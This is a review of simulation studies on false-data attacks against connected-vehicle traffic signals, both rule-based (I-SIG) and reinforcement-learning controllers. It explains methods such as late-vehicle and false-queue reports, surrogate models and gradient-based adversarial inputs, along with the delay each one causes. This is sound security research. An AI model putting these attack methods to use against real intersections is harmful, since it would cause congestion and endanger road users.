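# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learning traffic signals that rely on shared vehicle perception

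## Learned traffic signals and the vehicle reports they rely on

A traffic signal divides time at an intersection among streams of traffic that cannot safely cross at once. Most signals follow a timetable or respond to roadside detectors. Researchers have also built signals that use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Many of these signals rely on radio messages that vehicles send about themselves and, in newer designs, about the vehicles around them. Good timing therefore depends on the accuracy of these messages, and simulation studies have measured how much delay an attacker can cause by sending false ones.

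### How a signal allocates green

The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) defines an approach as the set of lanes that carries traffic into an intersection from one direction, whether it turns or goes straight. Here, a phase means a set of non-conflicting movements that receive green together, such as the two opposing streams of straight-ahead traffic on a main road. North American engineers use the word more narrowly. Their standard scheme gives each left turn and each through movement its own phase number, from 1 to 8, and the controller runs compatible phases in pairs. There are eight such pairs, so a learned signal at an ordinary four-way intersection often chooses among eight options.

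Every phase change wastes time because traffic uses the intersection inefficiently during the yellow and the short all-red interval that follows. Engineers therefore set a minimum green, the shortest time a phase must run once it has started. According to teaching material from the University of Idaho, the minimum must be long enough for the queue to start moving, but short enough that the green does not stay on unused after a very short queue clears.

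Traffic signals differ most in how they respond to demand. Under fixed-time control, which the Federal Highway Administration calls pre-timed, engineers set the lengths of the cycle and of each green in advance. They usually draw up separate plans for different times of day. Actuated control uses detectors to adjust the length of a green. The green runs for a set minimum, then each arriving vehicle extends it by a few seconds until arrivals stop or it reaches a set maximum. Adaptive control continually recomputes the timing from measured or reported traffic. SCOOT and SCATS, two widely deployed adaptive systems, do this with traffic models and detector data.

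Max pressure, which Pravin Varaiya described in 2013, is an adaptive rule simple enough to work through by hand. For each phase, the controller counts the vehicles waiting upstream and subtracts the vehicles already on the roads they would enter. The difference is the phase's pressure, and the phase with the highest pressure gets the green light. Suppose 12 vehicles wait on the main road and 3 are on the road beyond it, while 10 wait on the side road and the road beyond it is empty. The pressures are 9 and 10, so the side road goes first although its queue is shorter. The subtraction keeps the signal from sending traffic into a road that is already full. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate exactly how two extra vehicles in a count would affect the signal, which is much harder with a neural network.

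### Signal control as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning replaces the written rule with one that a program learns. Researchers model the task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the controller receives a description of the traffic, called the state, and selects an action. The simulation then moves the vehicles forward and returns a number, called the reward, that scores the result. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Training searches for the policy that yields the most reward over time.

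Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, used a fairly typical learned signal, which they trained on a simulated four-way intersection from Cologne. The signal controls eight incoming lanes. For each lane the policy receives the length of the queue and the time that the first vehicle in it has waited, which makes 16 numbers. Every 10 seconds it selects one of eight conflict-free phases. If the phase stays the same, the green continues for the full 10 seconds; if it changes, 3 seconds of yellow come first and leave 7 of green. The reward is

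$$r_t = \frac{WT_{t-\Delta t} - WT_t}{200} + \frac{QL_{t-\Delta t} - QL_t}{40}$$

where $WT$ is the waiting time of the first vehicles in all the queues, added together in seconds, $QL$ is the total number of queued vehicles, and $\Delta t$ is the 10-second interval. The divisors bring the two terms to a common scale. If the waits fall from 300 to 200 seconds in one interval and the queues from 30 vehicles to 22, the reward is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

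Training maximizes the sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per decision. A reward 100 decisions away, or about 17 minutes, counts more than a third as much as an immediate one. The policy can therefore learn to accept a slightly longer queue now for a much shorter one later.

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, gave their policy the number of vehicles in each lane and the time the current green had run, and penalized the summed delay of all vehicles. Stern and Kiani (2026), in *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, instead rewarded the reduction in total waiting time, counting a vehicle as waiting once its speed drops below 0.1 metres per second. Delay is all travel time beyond what an empty road would require, while waiting time includes only time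 spent below that speed, so a car that crawls through a jam builds up plenty of delay but very little waiting time.

In the Cologne example, the simulator computes the reward from the vehicles' true positions, while the policy receives only what the vehicles report. During training the reports are honest and match the true positions. Saleh and colleagues freeze the policy before attacking it, so it cannot learn from the extra delay that false reports cause, or learn to rely less on those reports.

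### Proximal policy optimization

Both the Cologne signal and the one that Kwesiga and colleagues built learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO trains two networks side by side. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates the value $V(s)$ of a state, meaning the discounted reward that the controller can expect from there on. After each action, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic had predicted:

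$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $A_t$ is the advantage of the action, which is positive when the chosen phase turned out better than expected. Training makes a phase with a positive advantage more likely in similar traffic and one with a negative advantage less likely.

The danger in this scheme is overreaction, since a few lucky minutes of traffic could swing the policy a long way and spoil what it had already learned. PPO guards against that with the ratio $\rho_t$, the probability that the new policy gives to the action divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Training maximizes the average over many decisions of

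$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Both teams set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Say the old policy chose a certain phase 30% of the time and the phase proved better than expected. The objective rises as the probability grows to 36% and then goes flat, so there is nothing to gain from a bigger jump. If the phase proved worse than expected, the gain stops at 24%. Taking the minimum of the two terms matters when an update has pushed a probability the wrong way: the unclipped term then applies, and the next update can still correct the mistake.

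PPO is not the only option. Stern and Kiani trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run reward of each available phase.

### Training and testing in simulation

Policies are trained in a simulator because no city would let an untrained one control real traffic. The usual simulator is SUMO, an open-source program first released in 2001 that models each vehicle individually. Its TraCI interface lets an outside program read the traffic and set the lights while the simulation runs. Training takes many hours of simulated traffic. Saleh and colleagues trained for 100,000 decisions of 10 seconds each, or about 278 hours, and Kwesiga and colleagues ran 5,000 one-hour episodes, although the learning curves had levelled off well before that.

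In simulation, the signal that Kwesiga and colleagues trained cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement, relative to actuated control with optimized timings. This baseline is more demanding than the fixed-time control common in this literature, because most agencies run actuated control. However, the intersection was hypothetical and had no right turns, and the simulation used SUMO's default settings for driver behaviour.

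The same team tested how changes in demand affect performance. A policy trained on a single pattern of origins and destinations did worse than actuated control on some eastbound movements when the pattern was very different. A policy trained on three patterns still beat actuated control on most movements. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) names unexpected demand and road networks the controller did not train on as the two main obstacles to deployment. The counts are correct in all these tests, even when the traffic is unfamiliar. Kwesiga and colleagues leave imperfect data and failed sensors to future work.

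### What vehicles report

A connected vehicle (CV) carries a radio unit that broadcasts a short standard message, in North America the Basic Safety Message, about ten times a second. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, lists its contents as location, speed, heading and acceleration. A receiver at the intersection, the roadside unit, combines each vehicle's successive messages into a path. From those paths the control software can work out how many vehicles are approaching, where the queue ends and when the next car will arrive. The roadside unit also broadcasts which lights are green and how long they have left. Anyone nearby with a suitable radio can receive both the vehicles' messages and the roadside unit's.

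A learned signal can take its whole state from such messages. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) studies a signal that queries all the vehicles on nearby roads before each decision and treats their answers as true, although a sender can falsify them. A valid digital certificate can identify the sender of a message, but it does not guarantee that the contents are correct.

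Another, more ordinary weakness is that the scheme doesn't count cars without radios. In *A Cooperative Perception Environment for Traffic Operations and Control*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) estimated that real-time applications need around 20% to 30% of vehicles to be connected. They expected reaching that share to take a long time because the United States had dropped its plan to require vehicle-to-vehicle radios.

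Cooperative perception works around the shortage. A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) already carries cameras or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to navigate traffic. It can share what those sensors detect, so one CAV can report a dozen ordinary cars along with itself. The intersection then combines detections from several CAVs and any roadside sensors into a single picture.

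Chen and colleagues tested the idea by coupling SUMO, which simulated the traffic, with CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic sensors, which simulated the lidar. They placed one lidar at the centre of a T-junction and fitted others to between 0% and 5% of the vehicles. Software merged the laser returns and picked out the vehicles. It then discarded anything off the road, treated two detections less than about a car's length apart as the same vehicle, and assigned each remaining vehicle to a lane. The counts went to a max-pressure signal with a 5-second minimum green.

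For comparison, the team ran the same signal on messages from connected vehicles alone. Average delay fell as the share of connected vehicles rose, then levelled off at 10 to 11 seconds once that share reached 30%. With the pooled lidar data, delay was in that range at every share of CAVs tested.

The shares tested include zero. With no CAVs on the road, the lidar at the junction detected about 31% of the vehicles in the area, and delay averaged 10.6 seconds with the better of the two detection programs. With 5% CAVs, coverage rose to about 47%, but delay did not improve, averaging 11.0 seconds. The experiment therefore shows that a few CAVs can let the signal detect many more vehicles, but not that they shorten journeys. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the junction. Traffic was light and the signal had only two phases, so in many cycles it switched as soon as the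 minimum green ran out, which left little room for better data to reduce delay. A busy four-way intersection might give a different result, but their computer could not handle one.

The wider coverage of cooperative perception has a security drawback. A single sender can legitimately add many vehicles to the count, including vehicles that no other sensor has in view, whereas a connected vehicle that reports only itself adds one.

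### A toy intersection and the terms for an attack

The attacks are easier to follow in a very small example where two one-way streets cross, one carrying traffic from the north and the other from the east. Every 10 seconds, the controller compares the queues that vehicles report and gives the next 10 seconds of green to the longer one. If the queues are tied, the green stays where it is. Up to five vehicles can leave in each interval. There is no yellow phase, and no new traffic arrives.

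Suppose 4 vehicles are waiting on the north approach and 9 on the east. The east goes first and 5 vehicles leave, so each approach now has 4. The green stays on the east after the tie, its last 4 vehicles leave, and then the north's 4 leave. The junction is clear after 30 seconds. If someone adds 6 non-existent vehicles to the north queue at the start, the reported queues are 10 and 9, and the north gets the green while the 9 real vehicles on the east wait.

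The target controller, which the attacker tries to mislead, is here a single line of arithmetic. When the controller is a neural network, the attacker's knowledge of it matters a good deal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the controller's internal parameters and can calculate how a small change in each input would shift the probability of each phase. Huang and colleagues argue that black-box attacks, which are made without these parameters, are the realistic case because commercial signal systems protect both their hardware and their software.

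A black-box attacker can still build a surrogate model that imitates the target controller. Vehicles broadcast their positions and the intersection broadcasts its signal timing, so an observer can record the controller's inputs and outputs and train a model to reproduce the relationship between them. The attacker then uses the surrogate to design false reports and sends them to the real signal, hoping it responds the same way. At the toy intersection, a few minutes of observation would be enough to guess the rule.

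The budget is a study's limit on the attack. At the toy intersection, a budget of four fake vehicles is too small because it brings the north queue to only 8, against 9 on the east, but a budget of six is enough. Saleh and colleagues tested budgets of 4, 10 and 20 fake vehicles per lane, and since their attacker's approach has two lanes, the largest allows 40 fake vehicles. Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless their budgets use the same units. Saleh and colleagues also require an attack to be realizable, meaning that a sender could actually inject the false data. Their attacker can add vehicles to the queues on one approach but cannot erase real vehicles or edit the reports from other approaches, so it could not delete the nine cars on the east in the toy case.

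### Why the studied harm is delay

The learned policy selects from a list of phases that excludes conflicting combinations, so false reports of this kind do not turn all the lights green at once. Kwesiga and colleagues also block any choice that would cut short a minimum green or skip a clearance interval.

*Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023) describes the malfunction monitoring unit, or conflict monitor, a hardware device in the roadside cabinet that is separate from the software and checks the voltages on the signal circuits. If it detects power on the lights for two conflicting movements, or finds that the proper voltages are missing, it forces the intersection into a fail-safe mode, usually flashing red in every direction, regardless of what the controller has commanded.

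The monitor can't detect a green light wasted on an empty approach, because the signal is electrically normal. The attack studies therefore measure delay, waiting time or the number of stopped vehicles. Stern and Kiani suggest that long delays could lead to crashes by making drivers irritated and less predictable, but in their simulation they measured stopped vehicles.

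## 2018 to 2021: false vehicle messages against programmed signal controllers

The first detailed security analysis of a signal that relies on vehicle messages involved no machine learning. In February 2018, *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, by Chen, Yin and colleagues at the University of Michigan, showed in simulation how one parked car could congest an intersection by broadcasting a false position and speed. (This is not the team that ran the lidar experiment.) They attacked the Intelligent Traffic Signal System, or I-SIG, whose developers wrote its rules by hand and published them as open-source software, so the team could trace the extra delay to particular design choices.

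### How I-SIG plans its greens

I-SIG is part of a larger US-sponsored project. The project's final report, the University of Arizona's *Multi-Modal Intelligent Traffic Signal System* (2016), describes prototypes in Arizona and California. The university built them with the University of California's PATH programme and two companies, Savari and Econolite. Work on the wider system continued until at least 2023, when PATH finished the enhancements described in Caltrans' *MMITSS Phase III Extension for Additional Enhancements* (2024).

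I-SIG groups the eight standard movements into two stages, four on the main road and four on the side road. The movements run in compatible pairs.

At the start of each stage, I-SIG takes a snapshot of the latest vehicle messages. It estimates when each vehicle will arrive by dividing its distance from the stop line by its speed. It then builds an arrival table with a row for every second from 0 to 130 and a column for each of the eight movements. Each cell holds a count of vehicles, and the top row holds those that have already stopped. A false vehicle adds 1 to any one of the table's 131 × 8 = 1,048 cells.

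I-SIG then uses dynamic programming, a method that solves a long problem by storing and reusing the solutions to shorter ones, to search for the best plan. For each possible stage length, it calculates how to divide the green time and how long each vehicle would wait. A vehicle's predicted delay is its release time in a queue model minus its arrival time. I-SIG carries out only the first stage of the plan, fixes the order of movements in the second, and plans again when that second stage begins.

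The planner could in principle keep adding stages until every vehicle in the table had left, but it has to finish within the minimum green, usually 5 to 7 seconds. The developers told Chen and colleagues that planning three stages took more than 3 seconds on their roadside computer, which left too little time for the computer's other tasks. They therefore set the default to two stages. This compromise looked minor because, when no vehicles sent false messages, two-stage plans caused only 6.5% more delay on average than five-stage plans.

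### The last vehicle advantage

With two stages, each movement gets exactly one green in the plan. I-SIG first finds the plans that leave the fewest vehicles unserved, then picks the one with the least total delay, so serving a single late vehicle takes priority over any amount of delay to the others.

As an invented example, suppose the last real car on the main road will arrive in 15 seconds, 10 cars are waiting on the side road, and clearing the intersection between greens takes 4 seconds. Without false messages, the planner gives the main road 15 seconds of green, and the side road's green starts at second 19. If someone reports a non-existent car due on the main road in 45 seconds, and the maximum green allows it, the planner holds the main road's green until second 45, and the side road's green starts at second 49. Each of the 10 waiting cars is delayed by an extra 30 seconds, 300 seconds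 in total.

A planner with four stages would avoid the mistake and still start the side road's green at second 19. If one car leaves every 2 seconds, the side road's queue clears at second 39 and the main road has green again at second 43. This is before the late car is due, so no one is delayed.

Chen and colleagues call this weakness the last vehicle advantage. At a full intersection, it can affect more of the signal plan than in the example. When the late vehicle belongs to the second movement in a stage, the planner can also extend the preceding green, up to its maximum, to serve the late vehicle. The team found that under two-stage planning, a very late false vehicle was the most damaging choice in nearly every traffic snapshot. This was true of far fewer snapshots with four stages, and of none with five or more.

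### What one false vehicle could do

The attacker in this study has one vehicle with a valid certificate, cannot impersonate other vehicles, and can falsify only its own vehicle's position and speed. The vehicle needn't be in traffic, and the paper's example is a car parked at a nearby petrol station. The attacker also knows the algorithm, the signal's settings and the map, and receives the same messages as the roadside unit. I-SIG checks that a reported position lies within the mapped intersection, but it has no second source of information about the vehicle. Researchers later built detectors to fill this gap.

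To find the worst case, Chen and colleagues took 873 snapshots of moderately heavy traffic from VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator. They assumed at first that every vehicle was connected. For each snapshot they tried every place in the arrival table and kept the one that added the most delay. Total delay rose in 99.9% of snapshots, by 68.1% on average. The 68.1% figure averages the worst case from each snapshot and uses delays predicted by I-SIG's own queue model.

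The team also calculated that the attack left delay 23.4% higher than if the city had never installed I-SIG. They combined the 26.6% reduction in delay reported in earlier tests of I-SIG with the 68.1% increase caused by the attack (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234). The two percentages come from different settings, so the result is only a rough guide. Huang and colleagues put the largest benefit in the original I-SIG study at 16.33%, and with that number the same attack would leave delay about 41% higher.

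Trying every option took an average of 24.5 minutes per snapshot, but a real attacker would have about 4 seconds. Once the team understood the weakness, they could limit the search to about four candidates per decision, with little change in the average rise in delay, which was 68.0%. They then simulated a real intersection, using traffic volumes counted from an hour of video. The attacker sent a false report at every planning decision for a simulated hour. Delay measured from the simulated journeys rose by 66.7%, close to the earlier prediction.

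The attack was much less effective with five-stage planning and every vehicle connected. The best false reports either triggered a green for a movement that no real vehicle had requested, wasting at least 7 seconds, or extended an existing green by a few seconds. They increased delay by 11.5% in the snapshots but only 4.8% in the hour-long simulation, where real traffic often changed before the false report took effect. Roadside computers fast enough for five-stage planning would therefore remove most of the problem if nearly every vehicle had a radio.

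In Route Fifty's *Connected cars can lie, posing a new threat to smart cities* (2018), the researchers stressed that the weakness lay in the algorithms that manage traffic, not in the radio link. This distinction mattered in 2021, when US regulators reassigned the radio band from one vehicle communication technology to another. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles* that the switch leaves the threat unchanged because both technologies use the same message and security layers.

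### When only some vehicles are connected

When fewer than 95% of vehicles are connected, which I-SIG treats as a transition period, it estimates where the unconnected vehicles are before it fills in the arrival table. For each lane, the software finds the stopped connected vehicle farthest from the stop line and assumes the queue reaches back to it. It then divides that vehicle's distance from the stop line by 6.56 metres, the space one queuing vehicle takes up, to get the number of vehicles in the queue.

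One false report can therefore add many nonexistent vehicles to the controller's estimate. If the rearmost stopped connected car is 20 metres back, the software estimates a queue of 3 vehicles, but a false report of a car stopped 131 metres back raises the estimate to 20. The planner then favours these nonexistent vehicles over real drivers elsewhere. A single sender could do this in 2018, well before studies of cooperative perception, because the controller inferred vehicles that nobody had reported.

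In single snapshots, the false queue raised delay by about a third at every share of connected vehicles, with either two-stage or five-stage planning. The results were very different in the hour-long simulations, where Chen and colleagues used whichever attack had worked best in the snapshots for each setting. They used a late vehicle against two-stage planning at every share. Against five-stage planning, they used a false queue when some vehicles were unconnected, and the small extensions and empty greens when all were connected.

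| Share of vehicles connected | Rise in total delay, two-stage planning (default) | Rise in total delay, five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

A five-stage planning horizon nearly eliminates the last vehicle advantage but allows a different failure. The planner may postpone some vehicles to a later green, and a persistent attacker can cause the same vehicles to be postponed repeatedly. Left-turn queues grew until they overflowed their short lanes and blocked the adjacent through lanes. By then the planner was counting more than 80 vehicles in the through lanes, some of which did not exist, and gave the left turn only its minimum green. The blockage cleared slowly and soon returned.

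The paper reports one such simulated hour, with 75% of vehicles connected, in which the northbound approach first jammed after about 19 minutes. Nearly 600 vehicles arrived there during the rest of the hour. Around half took nearly three minutes for a trip that normally lasts 28 seconds, and about 22% took more than seven minutes. These figures describe a single approach in a single run, with a setting that is not I-SIG's default, and the 68% rise did not come from the same attack. Still, the same kind of blockage appeared on at least one approach in every run with a false queue.

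The team considered the transition period the more urgent problem, because the US Department of Transportation had estimated that reaching 95% coverage would take 25 to 30 years even with a mandate for radios in new cars. Since that mandate was abandoned, the transition could last much longer.

Chen and colleagues reported their findings to USDOT and to its pilot sites in New York and Tampa. Tampa had the shortage of data that I-SIG's estimator is meant to address. USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program* (2018) lists a planned fleet of about 1,600 cars, 10 buses and 10 trolleys, and says the operators were getting video detectors to make up for the missing vehicle data. According to ITS Digest's *Keeping the Green Wave Going*, the pilot used roadside cameras and radar to find the last car in each queue. A false report of a stopped car would probably have affected that measurement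 less, so the false-queue results apply to I-SIG as its developers published it, but not necessarily to the Tampa pilot.

### Critical intersections and attacks that helped

In 2018 the Michigan group studied how an attacker who can reach only a few places on a long road might choose among them. They simulated a stretch of Plymouth Road in Ann Arbor with six intersections under actuated control. The attacker falsified the readings of vehicle detectors, either adding vehicles or removing real ones. The group tested all 87,440 ways to attack up to four of the road's 20 signal phases, which took a computing cluster about 14 hours.

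The most damaging single target was the through phase on the main road at the second intersection. When the attacker cancelled the vehicles there, the controller ended every green at its minimum length. The westbound queue grew back through the third intersection and then to the fourth and fifth. Drivers at the third intersection had a green light but no room to move. Because their vehicles stayed on the detectors, they kept extending the green while the side street waited. Feng and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence that one compromised detector can affect an entire corridor.

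An attacker would not need the cluster to find such a spot. A simple procedure that picked the most damaging phase to attack, then repeatedly added whichever phase did the most further damage, needed 148 simulations. It found the best attack on one or two phases and came close to the best on three or four. The result on Plymouth Road shows that location matters a great deal. But it relies on cancelling real vehicles, which false vehicle messages can't do, so it doesn't show that someone broadcasting from a car could exploit this location.

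The group also tested every combination of attacked phases at a single hypothetical intersection. Under actuated control, the worst combination raised total delay to about six times its normal level. Another combination lowered it by 5%, from 38,396 to 36,441 seconds. That attack cancelled vehicles in both left-turn phases, where traffic was light, so those greens ended early and the busy through phases got the extra time. The attack could accidentally reduce delay because the original timing was not optimal.

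Adaptive control held up better in the same tests. The worst attack raised its delay by 34%, to 41,199 seconds, only about 7% more than the delay under actuated control with no attack. The adaptive controller was closely related to I-SIG, but it planned as many phases ahead as it needed to clear every vehicle. That may explain much of its resilience, since it didn't have to serve a late vehicle in its first green. The comparison is limited because the traffic model counted vehicles in 30-metre sections of road instead of following individual cars, and the attacker could change each count by at most half of the section's capacity.

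### An attack without the source code

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had I-SIG's source code, which is reasonable for open-source software but not for protected commercial systems. Huang and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, dropped this assumption in work they presented in 2021. Their attack appears to be the first on a traffic signal to use a surrogate model, an approach that others later used against neural controllers.

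The surrogate was a pair of decision trees. A decision tree predicts a number by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a queue is longer than 9 vehicles. One tree predicted the length of a whole stage, and the other predicted the length of the first green within it. Subtracting the second prediction from the first gave the remaining green. The team ran I-SIG for 30 simulated hours and recorded 2,206 planning decisions with the traffic that preceded each one. They trained the trees on 80% of these decisions and tested them on the rest.

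The attacker also had to discover which features of traffic I-SIG responds to. The researchers listed six that signal controllers commonly use, including queue length, average delay and flow rate. They added features one at a time and kept each only if it improved the predictions. The first feature they kept was the number of approaching vehicles. Adding the estimated arrival time of the last vehicle cut the average error for the first green from 1.19 seconds to 0.52 but did not change the 1.33-second error for the whole stage. No third feature helped. An attacker who had never read the code would therefore have found the quantity behind the last vehicle advantage, helped by its inclusion in the list. When the surrogate ran the intersection on unfalsified data, total delay was 1.5% higher than with I-SIG.

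To choose a false report, the attacker solves

$$\max_{X_a}\ \lVert f(X_o) - f(X_a) \rVert_2$$

Here $X_o$ is the set of traffic features that the attacker observes, $X_a$ is the same set after the false report, and $f$ is the surrogate's prediction of the four green times in the current stage. The double bars denote the distance between the two predicted plans. Suppose the surrogate predicts green times of 12, 12, 15 and 15 seconds for the real traffic, and 12, 12, 30 and 30 seconds after the false report adds a late-arriving vehicle. The distance is √(15² + 15²), or about 21. The attacker looks for the false report that maximizes this distance, given that false vehicles can only add to the traffic.

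This objective rewards a large change in the plan, which doesn't necessarily cause a large delay, as the accidental improvement under actuated control shows. In principle, the attacker could choose a large change that does little harm, so the results may understate what an attack aimed at delay could do.

One false trajectory per planning decision, with a late arrival time, increased total delay by 19% over five simulated hours. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues let the attacker change the number of approaching vehicles instead, using up to ten false trajectories per decision, and delay rose by 23%. Up to nine more false vehicles added only four percentage points because a late arrival can extend a green to its maximum, whereas a higher count lengthens it only a little.

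The study's threat model has one compromised vehicle with one valid identity, but the larger budget of ten simultaneous false trajectories would normally require several identities. The researchers treat how an attacker would generate the trajectories as out of scope. The 19% result doesn't have this problem.

The black-box result shows that keeping the code secret would not have protected I-SIG. The system cuts delay by 16.33% at best, so a 19% rise is enough to cancel the benefit almost exactly. The difference between this 19% and the 66.7% that Chen and colleagues measured can't be used to measure how much having the code helps an attacker, because the two studies used different simulators, intersections and traffic volumes. The attacker with the code also selected false reports by the delay they would cause.

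### False arrival times and other controllers

Other controllers shared I-SIG's problem. In *Falsified Data Attack on Backpressure-based Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, Yen, Ghosal and Zhang (2018) tested four versions of backpressure control, a close relative of max pressure. One gives priority to lanes with long queues. Another gives priority to lanes where the first vehicle has waited longest, so that a lone car on a quiet road doesn't wait indefinitely. The attackers were real vehicles that reported arriving 500 seconds earlier than they had.

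The attack had little effect on the waiting-time version when traffic was equal in every lane and one vehicle in a thousand was an attacker. Over ten simulated hours, the controller chose one of its four phases 1,838 times instead of 1,794. The attack worked better when traffic was uneven and five attackers coordinated from the quiet lanes, whose phase then ran 1,152 times instead of 1,005. Versions that added up every vehicle's wait, or combined waits with queue lengths, changed much less. The queue-based version didn't change at all, but only because the attackers could falsify times and not the number of vehicles. Invented vehicles would have misled it, as they mislead the toy intersection.

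The learned signal in Cologne also uses the first vehicle's waiting time, as one of two inputs for each lane. Training may change how much weight a policy gives this input, but an attacker can falsify it in the same way regardless.

None of the controllers in these studies learned from data. They were vulnerable because they accepted vehicle reports as true, and a few false reports could determine which traffic got a green light. A learned controller that uses the same messages starts with the same weakness, so extra delay under attack does not by itself show that learning made the controller more vulnerable. To show that, researchers would have to send the same false reports to a programmed adaptive controller at the same intersection and compare the added delay.

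## 2021 to 2025: small changes to the numbers a learned controller reads

A carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can alter its output completely, even if the change is too small for a person to notice. Hand-written rules usually don't fail this way. Researchers first found the problem in image recognition, where adding a faint, computed pattern to a photograph makes a network mislabel it. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. From 2021, several groups applied the same mathematics to learned traffic signals. Most of them changed the numbers in the controller's input directly, and vehicles on the street can produce only some of those changes.

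### From pixels to queues

A white-box attacker can use the same methods against a learned traffic signal as against an image classifier, with little modification. The classifier calculates a score for each label from pixel values, and the signal calculates a score for each phase from vehicle counts, speeds or waiting times. In *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020) sort attacks on deep reinforcement learning by whether the attacker alters the state, the action, the reward or the model. Most of the work on traffic signals alters the state.

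The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method, which Haydari, Zhang and Chuah (2022), in *Improving Security and User Privacy in Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers (TSC)*, credit to a 2014 paper on image recognition by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. The attacker replaces the state $x$ with

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, a)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $a$ for the phase it would choose on honest data. $J$ is a loss that rises as the network's preference for $a$ weakens, and the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which it changes with each input. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every input moves up or down by the same small amount, $\eta$.

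Suppose 9, 6, 8 and 6 vehicles are waiting on the north, south, east and west approaches. A simple controller gives green to whichever opposite pair has more vehicles, so north–south gets green with 15 vehicles to 14. Dividing each count by 40, the scale that Saleh and colleagues use, gives the state (0.225, 0.150, 0.200, 0.150). To favor east–west, the attacker lowers the first two numbers and raises the last two, each by $\eta$ = 0.01. The state becomes (0.215, 0.140, 0.210, 0.160), which corresponds to 8.6, 5.6, 8.4 and 6.4 vehicles. East–west now gets green with 14.8 vehicles to 14.2.

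No count changed by more than 0.4 vehicles, but the four changes together shifted the balance by 1.6, more than the original lead of 1. An attacker can combine many more small changes against a policy with dozens of inputs.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack concentrates on fewer inputs. The attacker picks a phase $a$ that the controller should wrongly choose, then rates each input $x_i$:

$$S(x_i, a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial f_a}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \displaystyle\sum_{a' \neq a} \dfrac{\partial f_{a'}}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial f_a}{\partial x_i} \left| \displaystyle\sum_{a' \neq a} \dfrac{\partial f_{a'}}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

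where $f_a$ is the network's score for phase $a$. An input rates zero if raising it would lower the score of the wanted phase or raise the combined score of the others. Suppose that in some learned controller, one more unit of queue on the east raises the east–west score by 2 and lowers the north–south score by 1. On the west, the effects are 1 and 0.5. The east queue then rates 2 × 1 = 2 and the west queue 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the attacker raises the east queue first.

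### Up to ten times the waiting

Haydari, Zhang and Chuah (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense in Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, tried both methods on learned signals in SUMO. Haydari's doctoral dissertation (2024), *Towards Efficient and Secure Intelligent Transportation Services*, describes the experiments in detail. The first target was a deep Q-network at one intersection. Its state had 32 numbers, the vehicle count and average speed in each of 16 lanes, and it chose among four green phases. The second was a grid of four intersections whose signals also received their neighbours' states, so each signal's input had between 82 and 92 numbers. One vehicle per second entered the simulation, with a random origin and destination.

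Without an attack, the learned signals on the grid had less total waiting time than fixed-time control, actuated control and max pressure. At the single intersection, max pressure did slightly better than the learned signal. The attacker then altered the input at every decision for five simulated hours. The team used a gradient-sign step of 0.007, the value in the image-recognition paper. They found that the saliency attack had to alter at least 40% of the inputs to mislead the controller, although one figure caption gives 10% for the single intersection.

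| Attack | Access to the controller's parameters | Rise in total waiting time, one intersection | Rise in total waiting time, four intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | Yes | about 10 times | about 6 times |
| Gradient sign | No | about 9 times | about 6 times |
| Saliency map | Yes | about 10 times | about 6 times |
| Saliency map | No | about 5 times | about 3 times |

For the black-box versions, the team trained a separate controller, calculated the changes on it and applied them to the target. This can work because networks trained for the same task often share weaknesses. The separate controller had different starting weights and activation functions and was trained on slightly different traffic, but it had the same number of layers as the target, which an attacker watching from the street would not normally know. The gradient-sign attack lost almost none of its effect,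 which suggests that keeping the exact parameters secret gives little protection against someone who can alter the inputs.

Waiting time returned to normal as soon as the saliency attack stopped, but took four or five more simulated hours to recover after the gradient-sign attack. If the policy were frozen and each hour began with fresh traffic, recovery should be immediate in both cases. The slow recovery may mean that the controller kept learning during the attack and trained on false inputs. If so, the tenfold rise might be due partly to damage to the policy, as well as to bad decisions that an intact policy would also have made.

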